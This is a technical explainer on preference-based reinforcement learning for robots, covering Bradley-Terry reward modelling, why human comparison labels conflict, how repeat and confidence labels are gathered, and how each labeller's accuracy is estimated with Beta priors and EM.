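# Modelling inconsistent human preference labels when training robot control policies

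## How robots learn from human comparisons, and why the labels conflict

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a robot using people's judgements about which of two recorded movements is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores every state the robot can be in and every action it can take. Training then adjusts the robot's policy (the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands) until the total score is high. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this formula. But people can usually pick the better of two attempts, such as two scrambled eggs made by a robot, even if they can't express in numbers what makes one good. Their choice is called a preference label, and the person who makes it is called a labeller.

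Labels conflict when two people watch the same pair of clips and choose differently, or when one person watches the same pair twice and gives different answers. These labels are often the only description of the task available during training, so the learned policy depends heavily on how the method handles conflicts.

### From recorded clips to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. The experiments are history by now, but the loop has hardly changed, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes much the same phases:

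1. The current policy, random at the start, acts in the environment, and the system stores the resulting trajectories (sequences of states and actions).
2. The system cuts out short segments and shows a labeller two of them. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds, and paid contractors needed three to five seconds for an average answer.
3. The labeller picks the better segment, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote each way. Incomparable pairs drop out of the data.
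4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each state and action a number such that the preferred segments get the higher totals.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against those numbers, and the new policy produces the next trajectories.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free computer-generated ones, though each human result comes from a single run. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called "Ant", where human labels did clearly better, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

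In the offline version, people label a fixed set of recordings and the robot never acts during training. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, fits a reward model to the labels, uses it to score every recorded step, and trains a policy on the scored recordings. Other methods train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

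Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces to Zermelo's work of 1929 and its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over segment $A$. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

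The probability that a labeller picks $A$ depends only on the difference between the two totals, which equals the logarithm of the odds of picking $A$. Labellers pick $A$ 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

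where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose $A$, 0 if the labeller chose $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It is also maximum likelihood estimation: the fit picks the rewards under which the collected labels would have been most probable.

Suppose ten people label the same pair, and six choose $A$ while four choose $B$. With $\Delta = R(A) - R(B)$, the loss is $-6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 4\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ and its slope is $10\,\sigma(\Delta) - 6$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, so the best gap is $\log(6/4)$, about 0.41, which represents a mild preference for $A$.

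If only three people label the pair and all choose $A$, the loss is $-3\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows. It is 0.94 at a gap of 1, 0.02 at a gap of 5 and about 0.0001 at a gap of 10. No finite gap minimises the loss, so maximum likelihood pushes the estimated probability that anyone would choose $B$ towards zero. But three labellers who had no preference and guessed would all agree one time in four.

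According to Newman, the likelihood for a set of many items has a maximum only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that has won all its comparisons gets infinite strength. A robot segment compared only once, without a tie, has either won or lost all its comparisons, so a data set with even one such segment fails the condition. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) repeats the warning. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), which compares the standard model with a more flexible one in simulations, also finds severe failures on small data sets. It tentatively attributes them to overfitting rather than to a wrong choice of curve.

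In practice, no reward reaches infinity, because a reward model is a network that uses the same weights for all segments and its training stops after a finite number of steps. The loss still favours ever larger reward gaps, however. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that, in reward modelling generally, a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and also assumed that 10% of answers are random. This assumption changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%. One wrong label on a pair with a large reward gap then adds at most $\log 20$, about 3, to the loss, where before there was no limit. For the three unanimous labels, the loss now approaches about 0.15 instead of 0, but it still keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

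### Where the conflict comes from

The Bradley–Terry model has one explanation for a split of six to four, namely a reward gap of 0.41. People can produce the same split for quite different reasons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL, gave several of these reasons a parameter each in a program that imitates an imperfect labeller. The core of the program is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\big[r(s_t^A, a_t^A) - r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\big]\Big),$$

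where $r$ is the task's true reward, $H$ is the length of the segment, $\beta$ sets how reliably the larger total wins, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives extra weight to the end of the clip.

- Slips. The labeller knows that $A$ is better and presses the wrong key. B-Pref flips an answer with a fixed probability, 10% in its tests, however large the gap. At that rate, four or more slips in ten labels would turn up on about one clear-cut pair in eighty, so slips alone are a poor explanation for many six-to-four splits.
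- Near-ties. The two movements are about equally good and the answers scatter. Nobody is wrong here. A low $\beta$ spreads the same scatter to larger gaps, and at $\beta = 0$ every answer is random.
- A labeller who changes their mind. Yuan and colleagues point out that the same person may label an identical pair differently at two different times.
- Labellers of different skill. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated a crowd of 100, each with its own randomness, short-sightedness, slip rate (anywhere from 0 to 20%) and threshold for calling a tie.
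- Labellers with different aims. One person rewards a smooth motion and another an efficient one. Yuan and colleagues argue that a single reward model then averages signals that don't belong together, and the average may be a movement that neither person asked for.
- Deliberate reversal. Xue and colleagues count adversarial answers among the hazards of crowd-sourced labels. A labeller who always reverses is in fact highly informative, but only to someone who knows about the reversal.

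The right remedy depends on why the labels conflict. Discarding suspicious labels makes sense when the cause is slips, but when labellers have different aims, it removes the minority's preferences from the data. The labels alone are often not enough to tell which case applies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of labeller.

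Label errors are also unevenly distributed across pairs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated errors that depended on the trajectories' features, how similar the two trajectories were, or how small the margin was. Under some of these patterns, a leading noise-robust method performed significantly worse, and in most settings a method with no noise handling could beat it. Tests that use only uniform random flips could miss these failures.

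Some labels conflict with the model even when people agree with one another. The usual formula judges a segment by its summed reward alone. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the change in state value over a segment, roughly how much better placed the robot is at the end than at the start, carries information about human choices that the sum misses. If two clips have equal totals, but one ends with the gripper poised over a cup and the other with the arm jammed against the table, people will tend to pick the first, while the formula gives both equal odds. *SP3O* (2026) repeats the objection, so the field has not settled it. Preferences can also be circular, with $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of rewards can reproduce that pattern.

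*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the benchmark's own reward on two data sets from Adroit, a simulated robot hand. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. The paper calls this noise, which seems doubtful, since pure guessing would contradict the reward only half the time, and careless but honest labelling less often than that. A rate of 60% suggests that people were judging something the reward leaves out or penalises. If so, the labels may be decent evidence of what those people wanted.

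### Too few labels is a different problem from split labels

Votes of six to four and sixty to forty both give a 60% share, so the Bradley–Terry fit returns a gap of 0.41 for each pair. But with ten labels, the standard error on that share is about 15 percentage points, so either an even split or a clear majority would be unsurprising. A hundred labels reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

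Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more labels reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves. The hundredth label is about as unpredictable as the tenth, and collecting more only improves the estimate of how the labels split. If a pair has three labels favouring one option and none favouring the other, the labels don't conflict, but three are too few to be sure of the preference. A method that looks only for disagreement would miss this uncertainty.

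Whether disagreement looks random or systematic depends partly on what people record. If some labellers prefer speed and others prefer smoothness, their differences on the same pairs look random when the labels are anonymous. Much of that variation becomes predictable when the data shows who gave each label.

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) start from the argument that the standard Bradley–Terry likelihood is insensitive to differences in confidence between trajectories' rankings. In a fixed data set, some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in very few, so a trajectory can rank high based on only a few comparisons.

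The Beta distribution, a probability distribution over an unknown probability, is the usual way to restore the missing confidence. Let $\varphi$ be the chance that a labeller prefers $A$ to $B$. The distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)$ has density proportional to $\varphi^{a-1}(1-\varphi)^{b-1}$. It is easy to update. After $w$ votes for $A$ and $l$ votes for $B$, $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(a+w,\, b+l)$. The two parameters act like running counts of votes for $A$ and $B$, and the curve narrows as they grow. $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ is flat and represents no prior opinion.

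A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value after combining the prior with the data. With a flat prior, the three unanimous votes give $\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$. The corresponding density over the gap $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)^4\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. It peaks where $\sigma(\Delta) = 4/5$, so the estimated gap is no longer infinite but $\log 4$, about 1.39. Newman interprets the prior as two fictitious games, one won and one lost, so three wins and no losses count as four wins and one loss.

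*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains that a MAP estimate depends on the scale used to find the peak. With the same flat prior and the same three votes, the most probable value of $\varphi$ itself is 1, so the gap is infinite again. The estimate is also a single number, so a gap of 1.39 does not show how few votes it is based on, whereas the width of the Beta distribution does.

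### Why mistakes grow once a policy trains on the scores

Overrating does more harm in robot training than in a league table, because training searches for movements with high scores and so finds the overrated ones. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 equally good ways of grasping a cup, and three people compare each one with a reference grasp of the same quality. About 12 of the grasps will win all three votes by luck. Maximum likelihood gives those 12 the highest rewards, and training steers the policy towards them. It would also steer the policy towards any dangerous grasps that won all three votes by luck.

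*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes the common procedure for online training. It begins with a phase without labels, in which the robot receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This gives labellers more varied behaviour to compare than random movements would. Then, at regular intervals, the system collects a batch of labels, refits the reward model and uses it to rescore everything in the replay buffer, the store of the robot's past experience. Between batches, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, trains the policy on the rescored data.

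With 1,400 labels from a flawless scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. It also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks. In a smaller set of trials, people did the labelling. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got top scores by walking on one leg, but after 200 human answers it walked on two. This shows that a policy can exploit a hand-written reward and that human labels can correct the problem. But the labellers were the researchers themselves, who presumably knew exactly what they wanted, so these trials provide little evidence about labels from a crowd.

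Two features that help PEBBLE learn from fewer labels could also make conflicting labels more harmful. First, rescoring the whole buffer applies both corrections and mistakes to all past experience. Second, Lee and colleagues by default chose the pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50. A scripted teacher that never errs answers such questions perfectly, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people's labels will conflict most on pairs that really are near 50–50.

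*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that in online training, the optimised policy can change the distribution of future comparisons. This mostly helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. New queries during training would have shown those volleys to a labeller. But the changing distribution can also hinder correction, because movements that the reward model underrates become rarer in new recordings, and labellers get fewer chances to prefer them.

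In the B-Pref tests, both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method did fairly well when the simulated teacher answered correctly, including when it declared ties or skipped pairs. Both often did poorly when it flipped 10% of its answers or drew them at random from the Bradley–Terry model. According to Xue and colleagues, contradictory labels make the learned rewards fluctuate, and policy training amplifies the fluctuations, which can make the policy collapse. Offline training avoids this feedback loop, but nobody sees what the new policy does until training ends, so labellers cannot object to its behaviour along the way.

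## Collecting labels so that disagreement can be measured

Each record in a typical label file holds two segments and an answer. If each pair appears only once, no later modelling can show whether a second person would have agreed, or whether the same person would have given the same answer an hour later. The people who collect the labels therefore have to plan to collect repeat labels from both the same person and different people.

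### What to record with each answer

Recording who gave each label requires no extra labels, and a random code for each person is enough. Researchers need these codes to check whether a few people cause most of the disagreement, and to distinguish one very careless labeller from a little carelessness in everybody.

Repeating pairs reduces the number of different pairs that can be labelled. If a project can collect 2,000 answers and uses 200 of them to have a second person label a pair again, the reward model trains on 1,800 different pairs instead of 2,000. These double labels measure how often two people disagree for any reason. Showing a pair to the same person again measures slips, near-ties and changes of mind, but not differences in taste. If people contradict themselves on 10% of repeats and each other on 30%, carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between them.

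The repeated pairs should be a random sample. By default, PEBBLE selects pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is near 50–50. Labels on these pairs may teach the reward model more, but measuring agreement on them would make the labellers look less consistent than they are.

People who have to choose between two equally good movements will guess, and the guess later looks like an error. An "equal" button avoids this, and a separate "can't tell" button covers cases such as a gripper hidden behind the arm. Either answer takes a labeller's time and provides little or no information about which clip is better. Ties also need careful storage because their usual code, 0.5, is the same as the average of one vote for $A$ and one for $B$. A file of averaged votes therefore mixes up agreement that two clips are equal with outright conflict. Skipped pairs should stay in the file as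 well, because people presumably skip the harder ones, and dropping those would make agreement look better than it should.

Asking annotators to state their confidence takes one more click per pair. If they know how sure they are, a single label with a confidence rating gives a rough indication of how strong the preference is.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two labellers each pick the worse clip with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

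$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If two labellers agree on 82% of pairs, their error rate $e$ satisfies $2e^2 - 2e + 0.18 = 0$, so $e$ is either 0.1 or 0.9. The correct value is nearly always 0.1, but two people who both misread the instructions and reversed most of their answers would agree just as often. Their labels on a few pairs with obvious answers show which value is correct.

A hundred double labels give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The standard error on the 82% agreement rate is nearly 4 percentage points, so the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. With 400 double labels, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

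The labellers may also differ in skill. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, their agreement rate $A$ satisfies $2A - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$, so a perfect labeller and one who errs 18% of the time also agree on 82% of pairs. Adding a third labeller on the same pairs gives three agreement rates for three unknown error rates, and methods for estimating each labeller's accuracy start from these equations.

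The weakest assumption is independence. Some pairs are harder than others, and they are harder for everyone. If the error rate varies from pair to pair, with mean $\bar e$ and variance $v$, then

$$A = (1-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^2 + 2v.$$

The last term is never negative. Variation in difficulty therefore raises agreement, and the simple calculation returns an error rate that is too low. Three invented cases show by how much:

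| Pairs | Agreement | Error rate from the simple formula | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard, $e = 0.1$ | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 64% obvious, 36% pure guesses | 82% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% obvious, 20% with a flaw that misleads nine people in ten | 96% | 2% | 18% |

A third label per pair doesn't separate the first two cases, since three labellers are unanimous on 73% of pairs in both. A fourth label does, because two-against-two splits occur on about 5% of pairs in the first case and 13.5% in the second. In the last case, even a large number of labellers doesn't help, because their votes look the same as they would if the majority were right. Finding the mistake requires an outside check, such as expert labels or a simulator's log of collisions.

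### Instructions and filters in a crowdsourced data set

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling platform and used it to collect a large public set of human labels for simulated robots. About 100 paid workers, none with a background in robotics or reinforcement learning, answered 2,000 questions per task for nearly all of the 30 tasks, which include walking robots, the Adroit hand, driving and Atari games. Each question compared two clips lasting two to four seconds, and workers could answer left, right or equal.

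The instructions were detailed. For the two-legged walker, a robot that is about to fall or hops on one leg ranks below one that walks normally, even if it gets further. If both walk normally, the one that covers more ground wins. The driving rules even specify speed differences in metres per second. Each worker also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. Rules like these should make answers more consistent, but they also change what any remaining disagreement means, because a worker who follows them reports which clip the rules favour and may prefer the other clip.

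To check quality, the team mixed in some questions that experts had answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They tested the procedure on a left-turn driving task, for which experts had labelled 300 segments. Accuracy rose when workers saw the examples and rose again with the filter, to 98% agreement with the experts. If the experts were always right, two such workers would agree about 96% of the time. That figure is not a sound estimate for the robot tasks, because it comes from one task with unusually mechanical rules and from labels that had already passed a filter designed to remove disagreement with experts.

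The filter makes sense for training one good reward model, but it removes some of the evidence needed to study conflict between labellers. The storage format is also an obstacle. Yuan, Hao and colleagues describe each comparison as a triple of two segments and an answer, with no field for the labeller. Data in that form can be used to train a reward model, but researchers can't use it to tell who disagreed with whom.

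One part of the collection helps to locate disagreement. For a simulated walker, workers compared 4,000 pairs of clips separately on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. If two people agree that one clip is faster and the other looks more human, but disagree on which is better overall, they see the same things and value them differently, which a single overall answer can't reveal.

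### Helping people see what happened

Labellers often miss things. Before designing a new interface, Lyu, Das and colleagues (*FARPLS*, 2024) asked 12 people to compare videos of a simulated arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin, and then explain their choices. One participant hadn't noticed the can bump the table. Another first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure, but changed his priorities partway through after seeing that the robot could still grasp it. A flaw that is hard to see in the video will probably mislead many labellers in the same direction, which is the last case in the table above. A change of criteria makes one person's early and late labels conflict, which is a good reason to store the order of the answers.

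FARPLS, the resulting system, adds several aids to the usual pair of videos. Buttons let people jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. Charts show where a trajectory is unusual compared with the rest of the data set. Early questions compare clearly different trajectories, so that people see the range of behaviour before they have to judge similar ones. The system periodically repeats an earlier pair, then shows encouragement if the two answers match or suggests a break if they don't.

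In the main study, 42 people gave 115 labels each. Half the people used FARPLS and half used a plain interface. Ten of each person's labels were repeats. The plain-interface group gave the same answer on 79% of repeats and the FARPLS group on 89%, a significant difference. If the inconsistencies were independent random slips, the slip rate under the agreement formula would be about 12% for the plain interface and 6% for FARPLS.

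The cause is uncertain because FARPLS changed the display, the order of questions and the feedback together. Its users also knew that someone was checking their consistency, which may have encouraged them to remember old answers. The system drew repeats from everything labelled so far, so early pairs had more chances to come up again, and in FARPLS these were the easier ones. A person can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by missing the same collision twice. Ten repeats are too few to judge an individual. Chance alone would give the plain-interface scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and the actual figure was 15.

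FARPLS users took 39% longer, about 31 minutes in total rather than 23. Random slips at rate $s$ multiply every preference margin by $1-2s$, so the number of labels needed to detect a small margin grows as $1/(1-2s)^2$. By this rough estimate, a FARPLS label carried about a third more information than a plain one, so an hour of labelling yielded roughly the same amount of information either way. A better reason to use such an interface is that it may prevent mistakes that labellers share, which extra labels would not correct.

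### Asking how sure people are

One group in Lyu and colleagues' study was clearly more consistent than the other, but the two reported similar confidence (4.8 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale, not a significant difference). Lyu and colleagues suspect overconfidence. However, they asked for only one confidence rating, at the end of the session, and people may still know which of their individual answers were unreliable.

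Uncertainty-unified preference learning (UUPL) relies on this. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, describe a user whose robot can carry coffee over her keyboard or over her headphones. She values both and picks the headphones route with some hesitation. An ordinary label would record a preference for passing over the headphones, when she would much rather the robot avoided both. UUPL therefore asks for one of four levels with every choice, from very confident to very uncertain, and turns level $\ell$ into a number $u_\ell$ in the choice model

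$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{u_\ell}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the Bradley–Terry curve. With a reward gap of 1, the probability of choosing $A$ is almost 100% when $u_\ell = 0.1$ and 63% when $u_\ell = 3$.

The rewards themselves come from a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown reward as a random function. It gives every trajectory a mean, which is the best estimate of its reward, and a variance, which is large for trajectories unlike any that the user has compared. The variance represents epistemic uncertainty. UUPL finds the means as a MAP estimate,

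$$\hat f = \arg\max_f \; \sum_i \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A_i)-f(B_i)}{u_{\ell_i}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} f^{\top} K^{-1} f.$$

The sum raises the reward of the trajectory the user chose in each pair relative to the other. The last term, the prior, pulls rewards towards zero and uses the matrix $K$ of similarities between trajectories to keep the rewards of similar trajectories close.

Choosing $u_\ell$ is complicated because the estimated gap does not always shrink as $u$ grows. For one comparison between two very dissimilar trajectories, the gap is 0.26 at $u = 0.1$, 0.77 at $u = 1$, 0.47 at $u = 3$ and 0.16 at $u = 10$. At very small $u$, even a narrow gap makes the answer nearly certain, so the prior keeps the gap narrow. A very confident answer assigned such a small $u$ would therefore produce a weak preference. Peng and colleagues avoid this by using only the range where the gap shrinks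 as $u$ grows. They give "very confident" the largest gap in that range, "confident" two thirds of it, "uncertain" one third and "very uncertain" almost none. In the example, the gaps would be about 0.77, 0.51, 0.26 and 0.001. They also use the stated levels to rescale the variance, so a hesitant answer affects both the robot's estimate and the uncertainty around it.

One user may say "confident" where another would say "very confident", so UUPL calibrates the four numbers for each user. Users see pairs with made-up reward values and answer as if those values were their own. Because the true reward gap is known, the answers show how large a gap each user means by each confidence level.

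Peng and colleagues report significantly higher prediction accuracy than three competing methods on three simulated tasks, and participants in their user studies also rated UUPL higher. However, the calibration only measures how people put known numbers into words, and someone who misses a collision on video may be very confident and wrong. Showing labellers the same pairs twice would be an easy way to test for this. If a labeller's "very confident" answers change on a second viewing as often as their "uncertain" ones, the confidence levels don't indicate where that person makes mistakes.

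### Directing attention to one feature

Some noise comes from asking people to weigh too much at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features of the task. An existing method detects the neglected features. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards the robot's beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should most reduce the robot's remaining uncertainty, which tends to be a comparison between two options that differ on a neglected feature. It also tells the person which feature to look at, such as the distance to the laptop.

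The choice model gives each feature $l$ an attention weight $\beta_l$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,\big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]\Big),$$

where $\phi_l$ measures the feature over the trajectory and $w_l$ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by 1 on distance to the laptop and worse by 1 on distance to the person, after multiplying by the weights. With full attention to both, the sum is zero and the answer is a coin flip. If the labeller considers only the laptop, the probability of choosing $A$ is 73%.

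In tests with a simulated human and no explanations, the trajectories that the robot ranked highest earned 13% more reward after five questions than with standard active learning. Both methods pick the most informative question but start from different beliefs, and much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading beliefs about neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten answers, and the combination did best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Merker and colleagues didn't measure whether people repeated their answers more reliably, so less noise is only a plausible reason why the explanations helped. The study also supplied the correct list of neglected features, which a robot would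 have to infer and could get wrong.

Narrow questions lose information too. In simulations with only one neglected feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants made the same complaint and wanted to balance the features themselves. Datasets used to measure disagreement should record the wording of each question with its answer, because a person who picks $A$ when asked about the laptop and $B$ when asked which is better overall hasn't contradicted themselves.

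## Estimating how reliable each labeller is

If each answer includes the labeller's ID, the reward model can give more weight to careful labellers than to careless ones, and can treat the answers of someone who mixed up the two buttons as reversed. The two standard models do this by adding one number per labeller to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Accuracy and trust

As before, $\Delta = R(A) - R(B)$ is the reward gap between the two clips. The accuracy model gives labeller $k$ a probability $q_k$ of reporting the preference that the shared reward implies:

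$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced this version under the name Crowd-BT, for ranking items such as documents from the answers of paid online workers. The trust model multiplies the gap by a signed number instead:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta).$$

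Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use it to train simulated robots.

When the reward gap $\Delta$ is zero, both models predict 50% for every labeller. For a labeller who always guesses, $q_k = 0.5$ or $\alpha_k = 0$, and the prediction is 50% whatever the gap, so that person's answers have no effect on the rewards. For a labeller who reverses every answer, $q_k = 0$ or $\alpha_k = -1$, and both formulas become $\sigma(-\Delta)$, the prediction for a perfect labeller with the answers swapped.

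The models differ for labellers who are somewhere in between. With $q_k = 0.8$ and $\alpha_k = 0.6$ they agree on close pairs and diverge on clear-cut ones:

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better clip, $q_k = 0.8$ | Same, $\alpha_k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

In the accuracy model, this labeller gets one obvious pair in five wrong, which fits someone who makes accidental slips. In the trust model, errors disappear as the gap widens, which fits someone who has trouble seeing small differences. B-Pref's simulated labeller makes both kinds of error, and real people presumably do too. The choice of model affects how much harm one wrong answer can do. On a pair with a gap of 6, a wrong answer adds 1.6 to the accuracy model's loss, which is about the most it can add. It adds 3.6 to the trust model's loss, and that amount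 keeps rising with the gap.

Under the formula, even a labeller with $q_k = 1$ answers almost at random when the two clips have nearly equal rewards, so $q_k$ isn't quite the share of pairs on which the labeller picks the clip with the higher reward. Measuring $q_k$ therefore requires questions with obvious answers.

### A Beta prior on accuracy

Suppose one labeller gets 18 of 20 check questions right and another gets 2 of 2. Their raw scores are 90% and 100%, but few people would trust the second labeller more based on only two questions.

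With a uniform prior, $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, the results give $\mathrm{Beta}(19,3)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(3,1)$. The mean of $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$, so the expected accuracies are 86% and 75%, with standard deviations of 7 and 19 percentage points. If the two then disagree on a new pair, one of them must be wrong. With no other information about the pair, the odds in favour of the first labeller are

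$$\frac{\tfrac{19}{22}\times\tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{3}{22}\times\tfrac{3}{4}} = \frac{19}{9} \approx 2.1,$$

or a probability of 68%. The raw scores would have settled the matter for the second labeller, since an accuracy of 100% leaves no room for error. A MAP estimate of $q_k$ has the same defect, because the peaks of the two Beta curves are still at 90% and 100%. The result depends on using the whole distribution, or at least its mean.

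A uniform prior treats a labeller who is right 10% of the time as being as likely as one who is right 90% of the time, which seems too pessimistic for paid workers who have read the instructions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) starts every labeller at $\mathrm{Beta}(90,10)$, the equivalent of 100 earlier answers with 90 right. With this prior, the two labellers would have expected accuracies of 90.0% and 90.2% after the same check questions, so if they disagreed, each would be about equally likely to be right.

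With a strong prior such as $\mathrm{Beta}(90,10)$, the estimate changes slowly. If a labeller is right only 30% of the time, the expected accuracy would take about 200 answers to fall to one half, even if someone checked whether each answer was right. With $\mathrm{Beta}(9,1)$, which has the same mean, it would take about 20. The weaker prior seems better if most labellers will answer only a few dozen questions.

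Erskine and colleagues tested their estimates in a small grid game, where simulated trainers judged single actions right or wrong. They compared a learner that estimated the trainers' accuracy with one that assumed it was 80%. When the true accuracy was 60%, 40% or 20%, the learner that assumed 80% played poorly, while the one that estimated accuracy did well throughout. When the true accuracy was 80%, the learner that assumed it did better, so a team that already knows how accurate its labellers are should use that figure.

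### Working out accuracy from agreement

Check questions take up labelling time, and somebody has to know the answers. The alternative is to infer accuracy from how people agree with one another. Erskine and colleagues trace this idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the true labels and each person's error rate together. The problem is circular, since the true answers would reveal who is accurate and the accuracies would help to reveal the true answers. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

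1. Expectation. Take the current accuracies as correct and compute how probable each answer is. If $A$ and $B$ are equally likely beforehand, each vote for $A$ multiplies the odds on $A$ by $q_k/(1-q_k)$, and each vote for $B$ divides them by that labeller's ratio.
2. Maximisation. Take those probabilities as correct and re-estimate each accuracy. If labeller $k$ gave $n_k$ answers, of which an expected $m_k$ were right, a $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ prior gives the MAP estimate $(m_k + a - 1)/(n_k + a + b - 2)$.

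Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all label the same ten pairs. They agree on six, Cal disagrees with the other two on three, and Ben disagrees with the other two on one. Each person's accuracy is initially estimated at 80%, with a $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$ prior that adds one right and one wrong answer to their record. With these initial estimates, any two-to-one majority is right with probability 80%. One round of EM, which uses the labels but no known correct answers, moves the accuracies to 84% for Ana, 79% for Ben and 69% for Cal. After a few more rounds they settle near 87%, 84% and 65%. With these final estimates, a majority against Cal is right with probability 95%, but the majority against Ben is right with probability only 71%.

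The result depends on the starting guess. If every labeller's estimated accuracy had started at 20%, EM would have converged to a solution with every true answer reversed and Ana the least accurate of the three.

Robot data sets often have only one label per pair. The reward model can then stand in for the missing second opinions, because it has learned from other people's answers on similar clips. Suppose it currently gives $A$ a 90% chance of being better, and a labeller with $q_k = 0.8$ chooses $B$. The probability that this answer reports the true preference is

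$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

The maximisation step counts the labeller's answer as 0.31 of a right answer and refits the reward as if 31% of the vote had gone to $B$ and 69% to $A$. This method works only as well as the reward model, so honest labellers look unreliable while the model's predictions are wrong.

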